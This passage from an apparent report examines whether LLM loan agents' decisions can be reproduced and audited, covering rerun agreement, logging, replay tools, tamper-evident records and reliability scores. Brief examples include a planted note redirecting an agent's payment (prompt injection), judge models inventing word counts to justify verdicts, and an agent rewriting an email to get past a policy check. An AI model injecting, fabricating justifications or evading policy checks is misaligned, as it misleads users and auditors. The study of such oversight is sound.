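The single-agent figure was also a poor basis for the prediction. Five runs of 32 cases give 320 pairs, so an agreement of 0.9688 means that ten pairs didn't match. A case with any mismatch has at least four mismatched pairs, so all ten came from one or two cases. If only those cases had been unstable in the pipeline, its agreement would have been at least 30/32, or 94%. Most of the pipeline's mismatches must therefore come from cases that the single agent repeated perfectly.

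The smaller model's results support the same conclusion. Its single agent scored 1.000, which predicts 1.000 for eleven calls, but the pipeline scored 0.938. A mismatch rate of 0.6% per call would produce that drop, and a test on 32 cases could easily miss such a low rate. Measuring each pᵢ directly would be better. Han saved every handoff, so the logs should show the call at which each pair of runs first differed.

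Han doesn't identify the cause of these mismatches, but it can't be batching with other customers' requests, because Han ran the models locally with a single stream of requests.

### Messages in a different order

Two runs can also fail an exact match even when every agent writes the same text. In Han's ten-agent layout, the agents that extract the facts, describe the market and state the policy each read only the case. If a bank runs them at the same time, their reports can arrive in any of six orders. If all six are equally likely, two otherwise identical runs would have different logs five times out of six. Han's analysis numbers the calls in an order that follows the flow of information, so arrival order probably didn't affect the scores, but it would affect many working systems.

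Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) gives the standard definition of when one event happens before another in a system without a shared clock. Event A comes before event B if the same process performs A and then B, or if A is the sending of a message and B is its receipt. If A comes before B and B comes before C, then A comes before C. Two events are concurrent if neither comes before the other, and the order in which a log lists concurrent events has no causal meaning.

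To compare traces by causal order, the bank records which messages each agent read before it wrote its own. Two traces match if they contain the same messages with the same links between them. The market report and the policy report can then appear in either order in the log, but a risk rating that an agent wrote before it received the income summary would still count as a difference.

This works only if the log captures every way one agent can influence another. Suppose two agents approve loans from the same budget of 100,000, and each has an applicant who wants 80,000. The agents never exchange a message, but which one acts first determines who gets the loan. The bank therefore also has to record each reading and each change of the budget as an event. Arrival order can also matter when an agent reads several reports, because a program that pastes them into the prompt as they arrive gives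 the agent a different text when the order changes.

### When only the wording differs

Auditors may object that an exact match of zero could result from paraphrase alone. Han's smaller model, run as a single agent without a temperature setting, had an exact match of zero but passed the comparison of numbers and permitted actions on 8 of the 32 cases.

Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, gives an example of how the wording of a trace can mislead. Dhage ran two open models 100 times on each of two synthetic tasks, one in finance and one in law, and measured the share of runs whose full trace matched the most common one. Dhage then restricted the agents to a fixed sequence of steps with one permitted tool at each. The share fell from 0.56 to 0.38 for Gemma 3 on the legal task, even though the restriction should have made the agents more repeatable.

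The agents' tools, steps and final outputs were already almost constant, but the plan that an agent wrote before it began varied. It might name a step "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. When Dhage required the plan to follow a fixed format, three of the four combinations of model and task reached 1.000 and the fourth reached 0.980. Part of this improvement came from the logging, because the program now recorded a standardized plan instead of the model's own words.

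Programs that compare texts more loosely can also mistake paraphrase for disagreement. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) compared safety analyses written by different language models. Their original program matched items by identifier and reported 100% disagreement when the models used different names for the same component. A replacement that counted shared words gave a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points lower than a comparison based on meaning. They treat the meaning-based rate as an upper limit, so the true gap may be smaller.

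Paraphrase doesn't explain the mismatches in the other 24 of Han's cases, where at least one text differed in its numbers or in the actions it mentioned. A changed figure could be the misreading that an auditor most needs to find. An exact-match score counts these changes the same way as a paraphrase.

Han replies that exact trace match tests computational stability, which is separate from whether two processes are materially equivalent. This seems right, because a match between complete traces shows that the runs agree under every standard that uses the recorded information, while a mismatch shows only that something changed. Even a perfect match is no evidence of good judgement, since one of Han's agents repeated its traces exactly while approving every applicant.

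The test is still useful to an engineer checking a software update. Before installing the update, the bank can freeze the tools, fix the order of the arithmetic and run a set of old applications on both versions. If every trace matches, the update changed nothing in those cases. If some don't, the engineer can find the first difference in each, and an auditor can decide whether it matters for the loan.

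## Does a repeated decision show that the process was repeated?

Suppose the auditor reruns the loan application ten times and the agent denies it every time. The simplest explanation is that the agent followed the same process each time. If its process varied and each run had a 60% chance of ending in denial, ten denials in a row would occur about 0.6% of the time. If it always followed one process that leads to denial, ten denials would be certain. The result therefore favours the single process by about 165 to 1.

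Ten denials in ten reruns don't favour a repeated process over one that varies but always ends in denial. Both make ten denials certain, so further reruns can't separate them. The inference to a repeated process is therefore only as good as the auditor's reasons for doubting that different processes lead to the same decision. They easily can when the agent has three permitted decisions and can deny a loan for low income, for missed payments, or because it misread a payslip.

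An auditor can treat agreement between runs as a modest sign that an agent's answer is right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) used agreement to predict which answers were wrong, and reached an AUC of 0.65 to 0.74 on three models, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' own stated confidence reached 0.48 to 0.55. These results don't show whether the agreeing runs followed the same process.

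### Splitting the agreement in two

Han gives a formula that relates agreement on decisions to agreement on traces. Take two runs of the same case. With probability A_T their traces are identical, and because the trace includes the decision, the decisions then match too. With probability 1 − A_T the traces differ. Let κ be the chance that two runs with different traces still reach the same decision. Adding the two ways of agreeing gives the pairwise agreement on decisions:

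A_O = A_T + κ(1 − A_T)

For example, the larger local model was run five times on each of 32 cases, with ten agents and the temperature at zero, which gives 320 pairs of runs on the same case. The traces were identical in 144 pairs, so A_T is 0.45. Of the other 176 pairs, 148 reached the same decision, so κ is 0.841. In total, 292 pairs agreed on the decision, so A_O is 0.9125.

In this pipeline, only 144 of the 292 pairs with the same decision, or 49%, also had the same trace. In general, this share is A_T divided by A_O. For the smaller model under the same conditions, it was 94%. Without a temperature setting, it was zero for both models because no two traces matched.

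The formula can't test Han's theory, because Han calculates κ from the same pairs as the other two quantities, which makes the two sides equal whatever the data. When A_T is zero, the formula reduces to A_O = κ, so κ is just another name for A_O. Because A_T can never exceed A_O, the formula does support the one-way inference that two runs with different decisions must have different traces.

κ also treats a changed comma and a misread income alike. One could replace identical traces with processes that match under an evidentiary standard, as long as the standard requires the decisions to match. κ would then be the chance that two materially different processes end in the same decision, which is what the auditor really wants to know. Estimating it requires a trustworthy way to recognize a material difference, and Han's program for comparing numbers and actions isn't reliable enough for that.

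### Seven unanimous cases

In another test, Han ran each constructed case ten times without a temperature setting. The traces differed at every stage in all 32 cases, but the decisions differed in only 25. In the other seven, all ten runs reached the same decision although the agents had written different texts. Han concludes that later agents absorb variation in what earlier agents write, so a stable decision doesn't prove that the process was stable.

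The conclusion is right, but this comparison is weak evidence that anything important changed, because randomly sampled texts of this length almost always differ somewhere.

Han's comparison of numbers and permitted actions is more informative, despite its faults. In the five-run tests without a temperature setting, the smaller model, working as a single agent, made the same decision every time on 19 of the 32 cases, but only eight cases passed the comparison. If both counts come from the same runs, at most 8 of the 19 repeated decisions (42%) came with repeated numbers and actions. When Han ignored the numbers, 18 cases passed, which raises the maximum to 95%. The auditor's answer therefore depends heavily on whether a changed number counts as a change in the process.

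### Two stable systems that disagree

Han also compared the single agent with the ten-agent pipeline at temperature zero, using the smaller local model and the same cases for both. Each system made the same decision every time it reran a case, but the two systems agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases.

Within each system, a repeated decision was good evidence of a repeated process, because nearly all the traces were identical too. But ten identical denials from one system do not show that the facts of the case permit only a denial, because the two systems agreed on only half the cases. Agreement on half is not impressive, since two unrelated systems choosing evenly among two or three permitted actions would agree on between a third and a half of the cases by chance.

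The single call and the pipeline made the same decision in 16 cases, even though the single call read the case and the pipeline's deciding agent never saw it. This agreement is also evidence against inferring a repeated process from a repeated decision.

Han warns against concluding that larger pipelines are generally more cautious. Han chose the roles, and a pipeline with a critic and a financial-crime specialist may lean towards caution because of those roles.

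### Decisions and tools in 2,957 runs

Khatchadourian offers a larger comparison on tasks where agents choose their own lookups. It covers 2,957 runs of models from 2024 and 2025, in 569 groups of repeated runs of one model on one case. In the result given in the abstract, all runs agreed on the decision in 84% of cases but on the order of tools in only 26%. That result is for Claude Sonnet 4 on the financial data task, with three runs of each of 50 cases, and it shows the widest gap of the 12 configurations.

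The table gives the percentage of cases on which all runs matched. It leaves out Granite, which never called a tool.

| Task and model | Runs per case | Decision | Set of tools | Order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compliance, GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86 | 100 | 92 |
| Compliance, Gemini Flash | 3 | 68 | 88 | 66 |
| Compliance, Gemini Pro | 3 | 68 | 59 | 41 |
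| Compliance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82 | 100 | 44 |
| Compliance, Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72 | 98 | 44 |
| Data, Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Data, GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| Data, Gemini Flash | 3 | 94 | 76 | 70 |
| Data, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84 | 56 | 26 |
| Data, Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 64 | 36 | 20 |

Across these 11 configurations, the decision was unanimous in 428 of 519 cases (82%) and the order of tools was unanimous in 328 (63%). The typical gap between the two is much smaller than the one in the abstract.

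A repeated decision is much stronger evidence of a repeated process in some rows than in others. On the data task, Sonnet 4 had 42 cases with a unanimous decision but only 13 with a unanimous order of tools, so at least 29 of the 42 repeated decisions (69%) came with a changed order. On the compliance task, GPT-OSS repeated its order of tools in 46 cases, and its decision varied in three of those. The remaining 43 account for all the cases where its decision was unanimous, so whenever GPT-OSS repeated its decision, it had also repeated its order of tools.

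Settings probably explain part of this contrast. Khatchadourian ran the local models, including GPT-OSS, at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and Sonnet at its provider's default. But the Gemini models also ran at temperature zero, and at least 12 of Gemini Pro's 30 repeated decisions came with a changed order.

A change in the order of tool calls may be trivial. On the compliance task, Sonnet 4 used the same set of tools in all runs of every case, so only the order or number of calls varied. The tools were a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score, and their order seldom matters. On the data task, however, at least 14 of Sonnet's 42 repeated decisions came from runs that used different tools. One of these was DQ-001, the negative trade price that one run tried to escalate to a person.

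When an answer was unreadable, the program filled in a default decision but did not fill in tool calls. This can make the decision look repeated while leaving the variation in tools visible, so it may explain some of the gap between the two. The unequal number of runs makes comparisons between models unsafe, but it doesn't affect comparisons along a row, because every column uses the same runs.

### The same path to different decisions

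The three GPT-OSS cases whose decisions varied along a fixed path don't contradict Han's formula, because a list of tools leaves out the decision. For such a partial record, the formula needs one more probability. If A_S is the chance that two runs have the same list of tools, and λ is the chance that two runs with the same list reach the same decision, then

A_O = λA_S + κ(1 − A_S)

with κ now referring to runs whose lists differ. For complete traces λ is 1.

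*Divergent Paths* (2026) tested something close to λ in AgentClinic, a benchmark in which an agent plays a doctor. The researchers kept every step of a run before the final diagnosis, had the model produce the diagnosis ten more times, and graded each one. The earlier steps mostly determined whether the diagnosis was correct. Much of the variation in outcomes came from medical knowledge that the agent's questions and tests never exposed.

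### What the agent typed into the tools

You also can't tell from Khatchadourian's logs whether the agent looked up the right person. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) recorded each tool's inputs as well as its name. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs at a temperature of 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

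Yagubyan scored the order of tools by counting the edits needed to turn one run's list of tools into the other's, as Rabanser and colleagues do. To score inputs, Yagubyan compared the calls at the same step of two runs and divided the number of inputs they share by the number of distinct inputs across both. If two calls set the same date, time and guest for a meeting but give it different titles, they share three of five distinct inputs and score 0.6.

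The average score was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for inputs. The final messages to the user were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons, even though the work behind them was often the same. The input score was 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for the rest, presumably because vague requests leave more for the agent to decide.

Yagubyan argues that variation in inputs is harmless but variation in tools is not. 90% of runs were correct where the order of tools was most consistent, and 61% where it was less consistent. The consistency of inputs did not correlate significantly with correctness.

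The finding about tools partly reflects the scoring, because a run that leaves out a required tool counts as incorrect and also has a list of tools less like the others. The finding about inputs is too uncertain to establish that they don't matter. Yagubyan measured a correlation of 0.12, but with 114 combinations of model and task, the true correlation could be almost 0.3, close to the 0.32 for the order of tools.

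The input score also counts trivial and serious differences equally, as one changed input each. Searching for "alice" instead of "Alice" changes nothing, but a wrong applicant number invalidates the whole decision. This study doesn't justify a bank ignoring inputs.

Yagubyan suggests a lightweight monitor that compares only the first two tool calls with those of a reference run, since 60% of first differences appear there. That share is less impressive given that even the hardest tasks averaged only three calls. The monitor would flag DQ-001, where the runs first differ at the second call, but only for a harmless reordering of lookups. It would miss the attempted escalation at the fifth call.

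### Reasons that change while the decision stays

An agent can also repeat its decision while changing its stated reasons. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) reports 100 combinations of model and case, with three runs each. The text of the reasons varied in 40 combinations, and in 38 of those all three runs still reached the same decision. Many of these changes may be paraphrases.

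*The Stability Trap* (2026) tested language models that judge whether a text follows instructions. Their verdicts were more than 99% stable. But when the instruction concerned length, the models supported the same verdict with made-up word counts that differed between runs, such as 185 in one and 192 in another. These changes are harder to excuse because at most one of the counts can be right.

The paper suggests that the models invented the counts after reaching the verdict. If so, the counts played no part in the verdict, and whatever did produce it may have been the same every time. Neither a changed trace nor a repeated decision is conclusive evidence of whether the cause changed. The auditor should reject the justification in either case, because a false word count can't support a verdict.

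### Rules that are meant to ignore differences

A policy is often meant to give many different inputs the same decision. A lender with a minimum income of 60,000 should deny both an applicant who earns 52,000 and one who earns 53,000 if nothing else counts in their favour. A system can also deliberately group inputs this way to make its decisions steadier.

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) does this for software that permits or blocks an agent's tool calls. For each call, a language model answers five multiple-choice questions, including how risky the action is, whether the user's goal is clear, and whether the inputs match what the user asked for. A fixed list of rules then turns the answers into a decision. If a user asks for a refund to Bob and a planted note makes the agent try to pay Eve, the model should answer that the recipient doesn't match the request, and the rules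 block the payment.

The researchers put 50 requests through the system 20 times each. All five answers stayed the same for only 6% of requests, but the final decision stayed the same for 42%. At least one answer varied for 47 requests, and the rules still gave the same decision every time for 18 of them. When the same model decided directly, without the questions and rules, its decision stayed the same for 32% of requests.

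Part of the gap between 6% and 42% arises because five answers have more chances to vary than one decision. If each answer independently stayed the same for 57% of requests, all five would stay the same for about 6%. The advantage over direct judgement is also uncertain, because it is a difference of five requests out of 50.

The better argument for the design is that anyone can read the rules. For example, when the user's goal is clear, the policy doesn't require the risk to be low, so one run can rate the risk as high and another as low, and both can end in permission. Someone decided in advance that this difference shouldn't matter. In Han's pipeline, the deciding agent also reaches the same decision from varying reports, but no written rule determines which variations it may disregard.

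Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can't check whether the model's answers are correct. If the model wrongly answers that Eve is the intended recipient, the rules will treat that answer like any other. The system can also reach the same decision for different reasons. It may block one run because the goal is unclear and another because the recipient is wrong, and a user would need to respond differently to each.

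### Which differences change the basis

A difference is harmless when the facts, the required checks and the reasons for the decision all stay the same. Dhage's agents, for example, only worded their plans differently. A changed order of lookups is also harmless if no lookup depends on an earlier result. A difference that a written rule is meant to ignore is usually harmless too, as long as the rule is applied to true facts.

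Two runs can reach the same denial on different bases, for example if one used the wrong income, skipped a required check or denied for another reason. An agent can also repeat its decision because it overlooks the same fact every time, as *DFAH-Bench* (2026) points out, and comparing runs won't reveal that.

The bank can use a fairly simple test for differences in the figures. Suppose two runs both deny the loan, but an agent's summary gives the income as 52,000 in one run and 25,000 in the other. The bank feeds each summary to the deciding agent several times, first with the minimum income at 60,000 and then at 50,000. At the lower minimum, the agent should approve the loan when given the 52,000 summary and deny it when given the other, which shows that the two original denials rested on different facts. If the summaries differed only in wording, they should lead to the same decisions at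 any minimum. It should be possible to try this on Han's existing logs of the local models.

The test doesn't detect a skipped identity check, because skipping it leaves the figures in the summary unchanged. It also doesn't detect a call that alerted a person in one run but not in the other. The auditor has to compare the tool calls to find these differences.

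## Must the decision be rerun, or is a record enough?

The bank's notice gives low income as the reason for the March denial. A counterfactual test would check that reason by raising the income and running the agent again, which requires a working copy of the March agent. A log of the March run contains only one income and one decision, so even a complete log can't show what the agent would have done with a different income. This is the main argument for making banks preserve a working copy of the agent.

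The main argument against requiring a rerun is that a bank can't preserve a hosted model that it rents. Han adds that even pinning the model's version doesn't preserve the complete environment it runs in. If the bank won't be able to run the same system at the audit, it has to collect its evidence while the agent is deciding.

Both sides need records. Even a perfectly preserved agent can't reproduce the March decision in September if the bank has lost the application and credit report. They disagree about whether an auditor who has good records also needs to rerun the decision.

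### What each method can prove

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Live rerun of today's agent | How often today's agent denies the application, using today's data | How the agent decided in March |
| Controlled replay of the March agent | How often the March agent denies on the March data, and which changes to the data alter that | Which path the agent took in March |
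| Reconstruction from records | What the agent read, looked up and passed on in March | How often it would have decided differently, and what would have changed its decision |

Suppose the agent misread the applicant's income of 52,000 as 25,000, a mistake it makes in one run out of twenty. If the bank kept both the payslip and the agent's summary of it, an auditor can find the mistake by comparing them. If the auditor instead replays the March agent ten times, there is a 60% chance that the mistake never appears. But only repeated replays can show how often the agent makes this mistake, which the bank needs to know to estimate how many other applicants were affected.

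An auditor can answer some counterfactual questions from records alone. If the policy is a written rule with a minimum income of 60,000, the auditor can apply it to the correct figure by hand and find that the applicant fails anyway. But if the bank has left the model to weigh income against other factors, nobody can work out the answer without running the model.

### Replays that can't fail

Some software replays a decision without running the model. Whenever the agent calls the model, the program returns the answer it saved in March. The replay ends in a denial because a denial is among the saved answers. It would end that way even if the provider had deleted the model, or if the model had originally picked its answer at random. A successful replay of this kind is therefore no evidence that the agent is stable or that its reasons were sound.

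Replaying a model's recorded answers tests the software around the model. If the raw answers in Khatchadourian's study had survived, replaying them would have separated the decisions the models produced from the defaults the program filled in.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agents that offers this method, called "mocked replay". In the evaluation, none of the ten scenarios called a live model. However, only two of ten workloads that used tools finished, because the software could supply saved model answers but not saved tool results.

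A second report with the same title, *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), covers the October release. Mocked replay can now also supply saved results for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. The report contains no new experiments, so it is not yet known how much this improves on two out of ten.

Only two of the five replay modes in the October release run the agent's program again. The mode called "exact" checks whether the original run had a fixed software environment and a seed for every model call, without rerunning the program. An auditor who hears that a bank "replayed" a decision should therefore ask which parts were run again.

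### When the agent asks a new question

A counterfactual test can easily lead the agent to make a call that has no saved response. Suppose the auditor raises the income to 70,000, above the bank's minimum. The agent no longer has a reason to stop there, so it requests the applicant's other debts. It never looked those up in March, so the bank has no saved response for that call.

When a call has no matching saved response, the test has no good way to continue. Returning the closest saved response gives the agent a false answer, and a live lookup mixes September's debts into a March application. NovaFabric's October release stops the test by default, which leaves it unfinished but avoids a misleading result.

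The further a test departs from the original run, the more likely it is to need data that nobody saved, which weakens the case for preserving the executable. To allow any test an auditor might think of, the bank would have to save every source the agent could have consulted, as it stood in March. The bank can copy its own databases, but not the credit bureau's.

Pang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DNative-Twin*, built a system that replays an agent's decision in an isolated copy of its environment. They offer three substitutes for a live tool, each of which answers a different question. For an agent that checks a budget before approving a purchase, these are:

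- **The saved response.** Does the rest of the process repeat, given what the agent saw at the time?
- **A read-only copy of the tool.** What does the agent do with the budget data now in the copy?
- **A stand-in that returns a chosen result, such as a timeout.** How does the agent handle that result, without placing a real order?

In their tests, all three gave the same result when the budget and supplier data didn't change. When the data did change, the saved response still showed the old data, while the copy showed the new data. A replay result is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor knows which substitute the bank used.

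NovaFabric has an experimental mode for counterfactual tests, but it can't yet run the auditor's test. If the auditor replaces a model's answer, the running agent receives the new answer. But if the auditor replaces a tool's result, such as the income in a credit report, the change appears only in the output record, and the agent never reads it.

### Two bits

If the auditor can't rerun the agent, the record must contain enough information to tell the possible explanations apart. Information theory gives a lower bound on how much. Suppose the record contains only the word "denied", and four materially different profiles could equally well have led to it: low income, high debt, missed payments or a short credit history. One yes-or-no answer could still leave the auditor guessing between two profiles. To identify the right one reliably, the auditor needs at least two such answers, or two bits,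 because log₂ 4 = 2.

More generally, if profile i has probability pᵢ once the decision is known, the record must supply on average at least

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

bits. If low income accounts for 70% of denials and each of the other profiles for 10%, the minimum falls to about 1.36 bits, since the auditor would usually be right to assume low income.

Storing that many bits is necessary but not sufficient. A scan of the applicant's passport takes up millions of bits and may not help the auditor at all. The bank might instead record two answers, whether the income was below the minimum and whether the debt was above the limit. These take up two bits, but both answers are "no" for the missed-payments profile and the short-history profile, so the auditor can't tell those two apart. The record therefore supplies only 1.5 bits of relevant information on average.

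The bound also assumes that the record is true. If the agent wrote "low income" but reacted to something else in the file, the record singles out the wrong one of the four profiles.

The bound is easy to meet in practice. Twenty bits can distinguish about a million equally likely profiles, and a single sentence of stored text takes up far more than that. The hard part is deciding, when writing the record, which differences an auditor will care about months later.

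### The field nobody recorded

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how one omission can make it impossible to check compliance from a log, however many events the log contains. Suppose a policy requires a person's approval before an agent uses a certain tool. If the log doesn't record approvals, nobody can determine from it whether the agent complied. The researchers treat "undecidable" as a third verdict alongside compliance and violation.

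They argue that an auditor can defend a verdict only if the record meets five conditions. The auditor must be able to recover the agent's actions, see the steps around them, check them against the policy, trace who was responsible, and trust that nobody altered the record. The second condition matters in their example, where an agent's first email fails a policy check, so the agent rewrites it and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that went out, the auditor can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or a way around the policy.

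Software that compares incomplete records can miss failures. Pang and colleagues simulated 40 replays in which a tool timed out but the graph of the decision could not represent the timeout. A detector that used only the graph classified all 40 as harmless.

The researchers then built 300 test cases, 90 of which the detector should have marked as unresolved because the evidence couldn't settle them. It found none of the 90 from the graph alone, 60 when it also had the state of the tools, and all 90 when it had the results of separate verification checks. The perfect score is limited evidence of how well the detector works, because the researchers supplied the verification results themselves and none of the 300 cases belonged to their most serious category. But the detector's failure with the graph alone shows that two matching records don't establish that two runs matched.

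The fields a bank gets by default depend partly on its software. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) applied the same seven-property checklist to six record formats, including those of Amazon's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent tools. Completeness ranged from 42.9% (three properties) to 85.7% (six). Only the agent's reasoning was missing from every format, while the availability of four other properties depended on the format.

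This is a small pilot by a single author, who also wrote the checklist and the software that applied it. The pilot used one example of each format, made to demonstrate that software, rather than logs from working agents. The results also depend on how each tool is configured, so they aren't a ranking of the vendors. The missing reasoning may matter less than it seems, since models' explanations of their answers often leave out what influenced them.

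It's also unclear how many working agents have gaps like these. Nian and colleagues cite a security scan of six well-known open-source projects that produced 617 findings, 44% of them critical. But the scanner looked for weaknesses such as tools that accept unchecked input from the model (64% of the findings) and didn't measure whether the projects' logs could support an audit.

Nobody can fully repair a missing log afterwards. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's text, so that an auditor with the key can later identify which agent wrote which part. It attributed 82% to 87% of text fragments correctly in groups of four to six agents. When every agent identifier was removed, it scored only 21.5% to 24.5%. The researchers call this non-trivial because other methods reached 4.2% at most, but if the score counts single attributions, guessing among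 four to six agents would give 17% to 25%. The method also has to be in place before the agents write anything, and it can't show whether they complied with a policy.

### Signed and still false

The bank writes and stores the records that an auditor uses to judge it. A hash chain makes these records harder to alter. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an entry breaks its link to the next one. But a bank that controls the log could recompute all the later hashes. To rule this out, the bank has to send a hash to an outsider when it writes the records, for example to a service that signs and dates the hash.

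NovaFabric combines these methods. It signs the record of a run, can have an outside service timestamp it, and adds it to a log that only allows additions. It then exports the result as an evidence bundle, a file an auditor can check without access to the bank's systems. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's evaluation, verification detected all three kinds of tampering tested. When the evaluation appeared in September, no independent verifier had tried to check a bundle.

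The bundle includes the key for checking its signature, so passing the check shows only that the bundle is consistent with itself, unless the auditor already knows the bank's key from another source. Whoever holds the signing key can also sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. For example, a timestamped seal from March reveals the edit if a clerk changes the income in the trace from 25,000 to 52,000 in June, but it can't reveal the error if the bank's software wrote 52,000 in the first place.

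A sealed record can also be incomplete. NovaFabric captured every model call and every protocol-based tool call it should have, but it captured on average only 65% of the kinds of evidence the test scenarios called for. By default, the agent also keeps working when the recorder fails. The October release flags such gaps in the record but doesn't fill them.

The table separates what NovaFabric can do from what it can't do yet, using Seyedkazemi Ardebili's own labels for the October release.

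| Label | Functions |
|---|---|
| Works today | Recording model calls, mocked replay, local signing and timestamps, evidence bundles |
| Experimental | Counterfactual replay, saved results for tools outside the common protocol, checks on who a signer is, separate encryption of each person's data |
| Planned | Storing less of each prompt, aborting a run that can't be sealed, tying approvals to a person's login |

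A rerun can independently show that a record is false, but only if the agent repeats its work exactly and the auditor can confirm that the agent is the March version. If the agent used a hosted model that is no longer available, the auditor can turn to records that the bank doesn't control. The credit bureau may still have a record of what it returned, and the model's provider may have kept the request. Nian and colleagues list combining partial records from several parties as an unsolved problem.

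### What it costs to keep

Speed and disk space are minor objections to keeping a record. Nian and colleagues developed a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of it. They report that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to answer. An independent test would be useful, but the added delay is very small by comparison. If each decision leaves 100 kilobytes of text, a million decisions fit on a 100-gigabyte disk. Snapshots of whole databases would take up far more space.

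Privacy is a more serious problem. An auditor can find a misread income because the record includes the applicant's payslip and credit report, which are private. NovaFabric stores full prompts and model answers at every setting, including the one called "minimal", and its scanner for secrets doesn't recognize passwords or personal data in general. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges this and advises users to treat NovaFabric as a system that stores prompts.

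Storing less makes replay harder. At its less detailed settings, NovaFabric keeps only hashes of some tool results, and a replay can't give the agent a hash in place of a credit report. A hash still lets the auditor confirm that a payslip the applicant produces in September is the same one the agent read in March. But an ordinary hash does little to hide a short value such as an income, because anyone with the hash can hash every plausible income and see which one matches.

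Keeping evidence for an audit can also conflict with a duty to delete it. In NovaFabric, a single legal hold, which preserves records for a dispute, currently blocks erasure of all personal data in the same registry. One contested loan could therefore delay deletion for every other applicant in that registry.

With proprietary models, the cost falls partly on the provider, which would have to keep old versions running or rerun disputed cases for auditors.

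Han suggests matching the evidence to the agent's authority. Han distinguishes agents that assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously, and defines the "Verifiability Gap" as

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

The formula is more an obligation than a calculation, since verification has no obvious unit. But the principle is sensible. For example, a bank can keep fewer records if an agent only summarizes applications for a loan officer than if the agent issues denials itself.

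### Testing the reasons in March

A bank can avoid part of the dispute by running the counterfactual test before it sends the denial notice. When the agent denies a loan for low income, the bank runs the agent ten more times on the same file and ten times with the income raised above the minimum, then saves the results. If denials fall from ten out of ten to one out of ten, the auditor has good evidence in September that income mattered, even if the provider has retired the model by then.

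Testing in March also solves the problem of missing tool responses. When the agent requests information about other debts, the bank can look it up as it stands in March. The bank only has to make sure that the extra runs have no outside effects, such as sending a notice or filing another credit inquiry.

Twenty extra runs for each denial may be too many for small loans, although a bank could test a random sample of denials instead. The bank also has to guess which factors someone will later dispute, and it has an incentive to choose tests its agent will pass. An auditor or supervisor could reduce that problem by specifying the tests in advance. If the applicant raises a factor that nobody tested, such as a gap in employment, the auditor will still need the March executable.

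## Can one reproducibility score guide oversight?

Someone at the bank approved the loan agent before it denied anyone a loan. Approval is a yes-or-no decision, so a committee making it would like to base it on one number with a pass mark.

The number of agents strengthens the case for a single score. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform. No risk committee can study a dozen measurements for each of thousands of agents, and a supervisor oversees many banks. Each bank also describes its agents in its own vocabulary, so supervisors struggle to compare them or spot outliers. A small bank choosing between two vendors has the same difficulty comparing their agents.

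A fixed score also makes selective reporting harder. A vendor that can choose among agreement measures will presumably advertise the most flattering one, and requiring everyone to report the same score removes that choice.

### An average of averages

Rabanser and colleagues offer such a score for comparing agents. They first average the measures within each area, then average the areas:

consistency = (outcomes + actions + resources) / 3

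robustness = (faults + environment + wording) / 3

overall = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

The action score is the average of the two trajectory measures, and the resource score reflects how steady the agent's costs are from run to run. Robustness is the share of its accuracy that the agent keeps when tools fail or return data in a different format, and when users reword the request. Predictability is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

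Outcome consistency makes up a ninth of the overall score. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the overall score drops by 0.067. If the agent also gets better at judging its own chances of success and its predictability rises by 0.2, the gain cancels that drop. A bank that monitors only the overall score would miss that its agent had started deciding the same applications differently from one run to the next.

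The overall score works better for tracking an industry. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models had made moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, a trend that is easy to see with one number per model. The separate measures help explain the trend, since recent models' confidence matched their success noticeably better while their consistency improved little.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average. They calculate it separately as

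safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and the worst has 1. An agent that does serious harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. If safety were a fourth area in the overall average, that harm would lower the total by only 0.0025. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. Even the separate score involves some averaging, because an agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks also gets 0.99.

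They also advise users to look at the individual measures that matter for their application and to change the weights if necessary. Their reason for separating safety applies to loans too. A denial based on a misread income may be rare, and it will barely change an average over thousands of sound decisions.

### Which cases, and how many

Any average also depends on the cases in the test. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is 35%, which describes neither group. If the test had equal numbers of both kinds of task, the same agent would score 50%. They also cite Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks. Some models led its overall ranking, but none was consistently best across all scenarios,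 so a bank that buys the overall leader may not get the best agent for loans.

Their formula for the uncertainty of an average success rate helps a tester decide how to spend a limited number of runs:

variance of the average = (variance between cases + average variance within a case / runs per case) / number of cases

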